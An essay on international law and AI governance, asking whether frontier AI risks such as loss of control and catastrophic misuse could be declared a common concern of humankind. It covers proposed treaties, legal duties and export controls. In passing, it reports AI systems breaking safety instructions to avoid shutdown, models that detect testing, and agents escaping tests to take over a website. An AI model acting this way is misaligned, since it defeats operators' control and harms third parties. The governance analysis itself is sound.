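A commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is optimistic about agreement. It identifies four dangers that recur in the policies of rival powers: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It describes the four as risks that "nobody disputes", but calls the last one the most debated and the hardest to define. The comparison with climate change matters most for loss of control, since states already have treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

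The article also finds that governments are converging on similar methods. South Korea and China both use roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a reference point for identifying the most powerful models. Several jurisdictions want tests before release, and New York requires companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The article recommends linking these "interoperable instruments" instead of pursuing global regulation.

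The measures in the article are evidence that governments worry about similar things, but weaker evidence of shared responsibility. Two governments can each require companies to report accidents at home without owing each other anything. Many of the measures are domestic laws and voluntary frameworks, which a state could drop without breaking a promise to any other country. The Bletchley signatories at least described the problem as international.

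*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, comes closer to the reasoning behind common concern. Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher based in Britain, led the work. They argue that individual countries struggle to constrain a technology that crosses borders, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". They conclude that states need a framework centred on the UN, and support this with China's idea of a "community with a shared future for humankind". They also criticise export controls, which China has obvious reasons to oppose.

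### AI safety as a global public good

Scientists have mostly preferred an economic label. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese researchers. In Venice in September 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao said it was necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They reasoned that the risks are global, and that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

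They proposed that states agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies and create institutions to coordinate this. They also proposed that developers be required to show that a model is safe before deploying it if its capabilities exceed certain limits, and that governments and philanthropists fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify what other countries are doing. None of these proposals depends on calling safety a public good, but the label helps explain why companies and governments might spend too little on it.

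China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 uses a similar phrase, but applies it to AI itself, which it says "can be an international public good". A powerful model is not a public good in the economic sense, because its owner can refuse access to it. China's phrase is better understood as an argument for sharing the technology, while the Venice statement is an argument for preventing harm from it. A government could accept either argument and reject the other.

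Blomquist and colleagues (2025) asked what would follow from formally recognising AI safety as a global public good, the label used in Venice. Their Oxford Martin School study, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compared AI safety with climate change mitigation, nuclear safety and public health.

The label "public good" fits only some of what "AI safety" covers. Avoiding a global catastrophe benefits everyone, and nobody can be excluded from that benefit. A published method for testing models can also be a public good. But a company can keep its best safety techniques secret, and the safe model it sells is an ordinary product.

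Secrecy can also be justified. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may be useful to someone who wants to make one, and research on controlling models sometimes also makes them more capable. States therefore have reasons to withhold some of what the common concern label suggests they should share. This problem hardly arises with cuts in carbon emissions.

The label also doesn't identify what states need to do, which depends on the type of supply. One good laboratory might invent a method of control that everyone can use, but preventing misuse may depend on the least careful country. The Venice proposals address both by funding research and asking for emergency agreements, so they seem to reflect this difference even though their label obscures it.

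### Proposals for a framework convention

Two proposals follow the model of the climate convention, with general rules first and detailed protocols later.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a framework convention with separate treaties on individual AI problems. A framework convention lets governments join before they have agreed on the hard questions, and it gives them a regular process for dealing with new ones. But governments may sign something vague and never agree on the protocols. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid with a wide scope and, from the start, specific obligations on issues where states already agree. They think this solution, though imperfect, may be the most practical one available.

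Amodei's ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is an obvious candidate for such an early obligation. Reporting serious incidents may be another, since the United States and China have already accepted a version of it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) drafted a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. It aims to realise and share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. Benefit sharing makes it broader than a safety agreement. That would probably attract developing countries, for which access to AI is often more urgent than safety, but it would also bring in the kind of dispute over money and technology that has slowed the climate and crop talks.

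The biggest practical objection to both proposals is that they could take too long. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force only in 2005, thirteen years after states adopted the climate convention. The ozone treaties are a more encouraging precedent, since a 1985 framework convention led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which was in force by 1989. But four years is still a long time in AI. The need for speed favours the hybrid model over a pure framework, and is also the best argument for starting with narrow instruments, as GCSP's article recommends. The weakness of narrow instruments is that states that agree to one have not agreed to negotiate the next.

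American opposition to global governance would hinder either convention. A hybrid whose first obligations covered only weapons and incident reports might have some chance of overcoming it, but the Centre's broader version probably would not.

### Does the right to life already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues draw on two parts of existing law to argue that states have a legal duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, even without a new treaty.

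Some argue that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay, applies to AI. They consider it a general principle of international law, since states apply it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology as well as the environment. They rely partly on the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion on the seabed, which treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but enough of them take it seriously to meet that test.

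They then consider the right to life, which is protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, in their view, by customary law. A state must protect people from threats as well as avoid killing them arbitrarily. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, extended this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and explained that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a person, because the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that a state can also be responsible for environmental damage that originates in its territory and harms people abroad.

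If the argument succeeds, a state with frontier developers would have to keep assessing the risk and create laws and agencies to deal with it. For dangerous activities, the European Court expects rules that cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and that make safety measures compulsory.

Critics of AI regulation object that its costs are certain but the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires "cost-effective" precautions, which means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a risk, not proving that the benefits exceed the costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a role for it for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty rules out regulation, but it doesn't determine how much regulation the law requires.

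The argument's legal basis is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating the status of the precautionary principle. They also cite the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks general international law confines the principle to the environment. States were so wary of the principle that the International Law Commission set it aside even in its guidelines on the atmosphere. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their systems are safe, but acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

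The human rights cases also involved risks very different from those of AI. In cases about threats to particular people, the European Court has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". It has been more flexible about dangerous activities, but those cases involved hazards near people's homes, such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Human Rights Committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away in a 2022 case, in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about Australia's climate policy. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, though it did find violations of other rights.

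The events of 2026 somewhat strengthen the argument. Now that the UN's panel has described AI agents escaping their tests and attacking another company, a government can hardly claim that loss of control is unforeseeable. It could still argue that a hacked website is not evidence of a threat to human survival.

Enforcement is another weakness, although Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that hear complaints. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, and it has not joined the Inter-American Court's convention. In 2024 the European Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. A court in Europe is still the easiest place to bring the argument, which is hardest to bring against China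 and the United States, the two countries whose companies lead the field.

Human rights treaties also bind states, not companies, so they reach companies only through what governments must require of them. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, and courts usually give states some choice in how they comply. The voluntary American accord would probably fail the European Court's test, which requires compulsory measures. But the United States is outside that court's jurisdiction and could argue that audits and early access to models are its chosen way of protecting life.

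## What declaring frontier AI risk a common concern would change

Governments that refuse binding limits on AI might still accept a declaration that its worst risks are a common concern of humankind. Such a declaration would probably require little of them at first, as was the case with climate change in 1988. Whether it would help anyone else depends on what effect the phrase could have in a field with much less law than climate change has.

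### Do the risks qualify?

The table applies Cottier's threshold, along with Soltau's requirement of a grave and potentially irreversible threat, to two dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them. The other is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to carry out an attack with very many victims.

| Test | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
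|---|---|---|
| Crosses borders | Yes: AI agents can act through computers in many countries | Yes: a pathogen or cyberattack can spread from anywhere |
| Needs collective action | Yes, but mainly by the few states that host leading developers | Yes, and by more states, because people can copy models that developers publish |
| Grave and potentially irreversible | Both, in the worst cases | Both, in the worst cases |
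| Likely to harm peace, stability or welfare | Disputed | Less disputed |

The word "likely" is the main difficulty. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers, a worrying share but still a minority, thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives no probability, but it does find that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

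States did not require certainty in 1988, when they called the consequences of climate change only "potentially severe". Loss of control qualifies if "likely" means a serious possibility, but nobody can currently show that it qualifies if the word means more probable than not.

The test of collective action is easier to meet, although unusually few states may need to act. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training, so "of humankind" describes the people a disaster would harm better than the states that have to prevent it.

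### Where AI differs from climate change

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but very few train frontier models. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models, and 91% of notable models came from private companies.

This concentration makes a response easier to organise, because two governments could reach most of the relevant companies. But it also risks letting a declaration of shared responsibility reduce pressure on the few who control the technology. Blomquist and colleagues want broad cooperation that keeps the leading developers and their governments fully accountable. Differentiated responsibilities could achieve this if they depended on AI capability rather than wealth. The United States and China would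 then have the greatest obligations, and a rich country with no frontier developer would have much lighter ones than it does under climate law.

A country that slows its AI development may lose markets to its rivals and also fall behind them in military power. Each government therefore has reason to fear that others will secretly break an agreement, and reason to refuse inspectors who might learn its secrets.

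Harm from frontier AI may come suddenly. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, distinguishes abrupt disasters, such as cyberattacks or AI systems that escalate a military conflict, from damage that builds up over years. Druzin and colleagues think humanity may have "only one shot" at keeping control of very advanced AI, unlike with climate change or the loss of biodiversity. The usual legal remedies are weaker here because most of them come after a breach. A court can order a state to improve a weak climate target while emissions continue, but an order to regain control of an AI system might be impossible to carry out.

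Finally, AI risk has no agreed unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same everywhere. The UN panel explains that models may have memorised the answers to public tests and may detect when someone is testing them. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the results developers choose to share. Training computation is the closest thing to a common unit, but it measures size more than danger. The panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions but may have it only when it is too late to act.

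### A draft recital

A recital modelled on the climate convention could read:

> Acknowledging that loss of human control over the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the catastrophic misuse of such systems, are a common concern of humankind,

The recital makes two dangers a common concern, rather than AI itself, so models, chips and data stay with their owners. The phrase "the most capable" excludes ordinary software, but a treaty article would have to define it, and the parties would need an easy way to update the definition. The recital covers military systems because it doesn't exclude them. Many governments would probably ask to exclude them, which would make the recital easier to adopt but would leave out some of the systems that worry other states most.

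The declaration would most immediately affect arguments about sovereignty. A state that had accepted the recital could still decide on its own controls, as Russia wants, but it could hardly argue that a dangerous training run concerned no other state. Governments would probably insist on another recital about sovereignty and national security, as they did about sovereignty in 1992, and this would weaken the effect.

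The recital would also guide how people read the treaty's articles. Suppose one article obliges each party to take "appropriate measures" to make developers test their models, and a government requires tests only for dangers to its own citizens. Another party could argue that, because the risk is a common concern of humankind, the tests must also cover dangers abroad. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that Switzerland made a similar argument about climate change in its 2024 written statement to the International Court of Justice, relying on common concern to interpret the duty to prevent harm more broadly.

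The recital would support a duty to cooperate. For example, it would strengthen the case that a government should warn others about escaped AI agents. But writing this duty down would be simpler. Governments could follow a fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents, which GCSP's article recommends, without debating what a common concern implies.

### What would need separate rules

A recital would leave out the rules and institutions that two proposals include. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would put safety rules in a protocol, a supplementary treaty. Higher-risk systems would need licences based on common safety standards, while low-risk AI would need no international regulation. Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries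 use nuclear material peacefully.

| What the recital would not create | What could create it |
|---|---|
| Standing to sue over a breach | Duties that each party owes to all the others, and a clause accepting a court's jurisdiction |
| Inspection | A right for inspectors to visit data centres and see test results |
| A limit on training | A protocol that sets the limit or requires a licence |
| A share in the benefits | A fund, or a guarantee of access to AI services |
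| A body that acts for humankind | An international agency with powers of its own |

Each of these five would take something from the leading states, such as secrecy, money or freedom to develop AI, so their governments are likely to resist them much more than they would resist the recital.

### A model trained in one state causes damage in another

Suppose a company trains a model in State A. During a test, agents running on the model escape and shut down hospital computers in State B, causing $400 million in damage. Something similar has already happened on a much smaller scale. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there. The EU is investigating.

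State A did not shut down the hospitals itself, and a private company's actions normally do not count as the state's. State B therefore must show that A failed in a duty of its own. The best starting point is the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. This rule isn't limited to the environment, so it could cover computers in State A, although governments disagree about how far it binds them online.

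They also disagree about how much care it requires. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, examines this in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026). He cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which describes a narrower duty than the one for the environment. The duty applies only if a state knows about the harmful activity and the harm is serious, and it does not require the state to prevent such activity in advance or monitor for it. The climate duty, by contrast, includes regulating private companies and actively seeking scientific information about the risk.

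| What State A did | Narrow cyber duty | Duty like the one for climate change |
|---|---|---|
| It learned that the agents had escaped and did nothing | Probably a breach | A breach |
| It never required tests or incident reports, so it knew nothing | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
| It required independent tests and enforced its rules, but the company deceived the testers | No breach | Probably no breach |

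The middle row matters most because, under the narrow duty, a government that asks its developers no questions is legally safer than one that asks and learns of a danger. The recital could help State B if both states had joined a treaty that also required "appropriate measures". B could then argue that a state that has called a danger a common concern must at least look for it. Without a duty in the treaty's articles or in customary law, B would have nothing to enforce.

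Causation might be easier to prove than in a climate case, because computer logs may link the harm to one company. As an injured state, B would not have to rely on obligations owed to all states, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction over A.

The case would be much harder if the company had published the model and somebody in a third country had removed its safeguards. Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. In Tran's more ordinary example, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. It may be clear that the chatbot's deployer is liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the foreign supplier is liable too.

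An insurance scheme might help the hospitals more than a claim between states. Tran considers several models, including the nuclear industry's, in which a plant's operator pays for an accident without anyone having to prove it was careless. A similar AI treaty could make the developer or its insurer pay even in the third row of the table, where State A did nothing wrong. A declaration of common concern might encourage governments to negotiate such a scheme, but it would not itself provide the compensation.

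### Why the Court's climate reasoning does not carry over automatically

The main customary duties in the United Nations text of the opinion concern the environment, which does not include hospital computers in any ordinary sense.

Jensen expects lawyers and some governments to borrow the Court's language for cyber operations anyway, which worries him. States would have to monitor private networks much more closely, which could threaten privacy. The Court also described a duty to notify and consult other states, where necessary, before activities that risk significant environmental harm. Jensen thinks applying this duty to cyber operations would affect much of the espionage states now carry out. He writes mainly about military operations, and his objections are less convincing for frontier AI, because a government could warn others about an unusually dangerous test even though it can't warn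 a state that it is about to spy on it.

Even so, requiring this kind of warning would be a new rule for AI that states would have to accept. The Court's argument that customary law creates duties owed to all states is also hard to transfer to AI, because it relied on environmental commons. Jensen notes that some writers already call cyberspace a "digital commons", but frontier models run on private computers inside states, and the owners can exclude anyone.

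The Court's other argument relied on the climate treaties and would be easier to reuse. No comparable AI treaty exists yet, but if states adopted one with real duties, the recital would be evidence that each party owed those duties to all the others. This might be the recital's most valuable legal effect, though it would depend entirely on what the treaty's articles required.

Existing environmental duties could cover some AI accidents. If escaped agents caused a chemical spill that poisoned a river across the border, the damage would be environmental regardless of the cause. For other damage, a court could reason by analogy, since the Court considered the probability and severity of harm, which also matter for AI. This would be a sensible way to develop the law, but a state could fairly object that it had not yet agreed to it.

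### Is the label too weak for the danger?

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI must never do. A recital seems an inadequate response to a danger of that size compared with such red lines.

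The usual reply is that rivals won't accept more. GCSP's article points out that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started with narrow, practical measures. But this history supports practical measures such as incident reports more than it supports declarations. It also supports the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas prefer, which would include some specific obligations from the start.

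It is also unclear whether rivals would accept even the phrase "common concern." Negotiators dropped "shared responsibility" during the 2025 crop talks, and the United States opposes global governance of AI. Common concern has the advantage of creating no global body, but after the Court's 2025 opinion, government lawyers will probably read such a recital more suspiciously than they did in 1992.

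The phrase would be worth having alongside a few specific duties, such as reporting incidents and banning AI-assisted biological weapons. It could do harm if governments adopted it instead of those duties and then claimed to have dealt with the problem.

### Would it license export controls or limit them?

Cottier's doctrine would let states restrict trade over a common concern once cooperation has failed. Unlike the EU's carbon charge, which applies to imports, controls on AI chips apply to exports and keep foreigners from obtaining a capability at all.

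A few states are well placed to use such controls. The UN panel describes several steps in the AI supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. These include building the machines that print the most advanced chips (ASML in Europe), making the chips (TSMC in East Asia) and designing them (Nvidia in the United States). The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it also limited how many chips most other countries could buy, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Blomquist and colleagues thought that American restrictions on technology transfer could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

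One safety argument for export controls is that a small number of developers is easier to supervise. But the controls encourage excluded countries to build their own industries outside any shared rules, and they protect the lead of the countries that impose them. A declaration of common concern could make controls adopted for commercial or military reasons look like a service to humankind.

Declaring AI risk a common concern could also have the opposite effect, by restraining measures that states justify on security grounds. When China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation couldn't review matters of national security. Ahmad and Bogdanova's idea of using common concern to restrain security-based climate sanctions could apply to AI too.

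Cottier's safeguards and the shrimp case suggest what the limits might be. Before restricting chip sales for AI safety, a state would have to negotiate seriously with the countries affected. It would also have to regulate its own developers at least as strictly as it expected others to regulate theirs, and sell to any country that met the same safety conditions. A ban on sales to a rival regardless of the rival's precautions would fail these requirements. So would strict controls abroad combined with voluntary commitments at home.

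A government could avoid these limits by citing national security instead of common concern. Invoking common concern is therefore more likely to legitimize export controls than to restrain them, unless a treaty contains the conditions.

### Risk, access and a claim to the benefits

Many countries worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about its dangers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue stressed that countries need capacity as well as access. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions.

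The dangers affect these countries too. The panel considers countries in the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. But if a recital mentioned only risk, poorer countries would be asked to share responsibility for a technology they neither build nor control.

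Developing countries could claim a share of the benefits of frontier AI as common heritage. Companies train models on text, images and code produced by people around the world, so one can argue that humankind contributed to the models and deserves a share of the gains. The argument resembles the one for Farmers' Rights in crops. If a developer with $10 billion in annual sales paid the crop treaty's rate of 0.77%, it would owe $77 million a year.

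Full common heritage status would fit AI badly, however. Nobody had claimed the deep seabed, whereas companies own the models and chips, and many authors own copyright in the training data. Open access, the meaning of "heritage" for seeds in 1983, would also conflict with preventing misuse. The UN panel finds that once developers publish a model, they can do almost nothing to stop others from adapting it for malicious purposes. But a country that depends on a foreign company's online service can lose access whenever the company or its government decides.

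Nuclear energy offers a more useful precedent. Chesterman recounts that in 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic energy, from raw materials to power plants. This was close to common heritage, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with states that gave up pursuing a bomb, and this bargain became the basis of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power, training and supervised access to models to states that accept safety rules.

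But the nuclear bargain mainly required restraint from countries that did not yet have the bomb, whereas AI safety requires it most from countries that already have frontier developers and don't need to be offered access. Poorer countries would have less to bargain with, although the leading companies want their markets.

A specific article on benefits would therefore probably achieve more than the word "heritage". The crop treaty has a fund without using the word, and including it would give the United States one more reason to refuse an agreement. Developing countries might still ask for heritage as an opening position. In the high seas negotiations, they got a limited reference to it, along with compulsory payments from developed countries. The Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which could receive such payments.

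### How long would it take?

About 37 years passed between the General Assembly's climate resolution of 1988 and the Court's opinion of 2025, but some steps were much faster. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 17 months, and the Court gave its opinion about 28 months after the Assembly requested it. The Assembly could request an opinion on AI without first declaring a common concern, and no state could veto the request.

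Even 28 months is a long time in AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued for the 28 months the Court spent on a question, systems could complete tasks 16 to 128 times as long by the time it answered. The judges would also have much less law and science to draw on than they had for climate change, where there were three decades of treaties and scientific reports.

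A recital adopted soon would therefore have to be useful long before any court interpreted it. Its first test would probably come when one government asked another about an escaped AI system and the other had to decide whether to answer.
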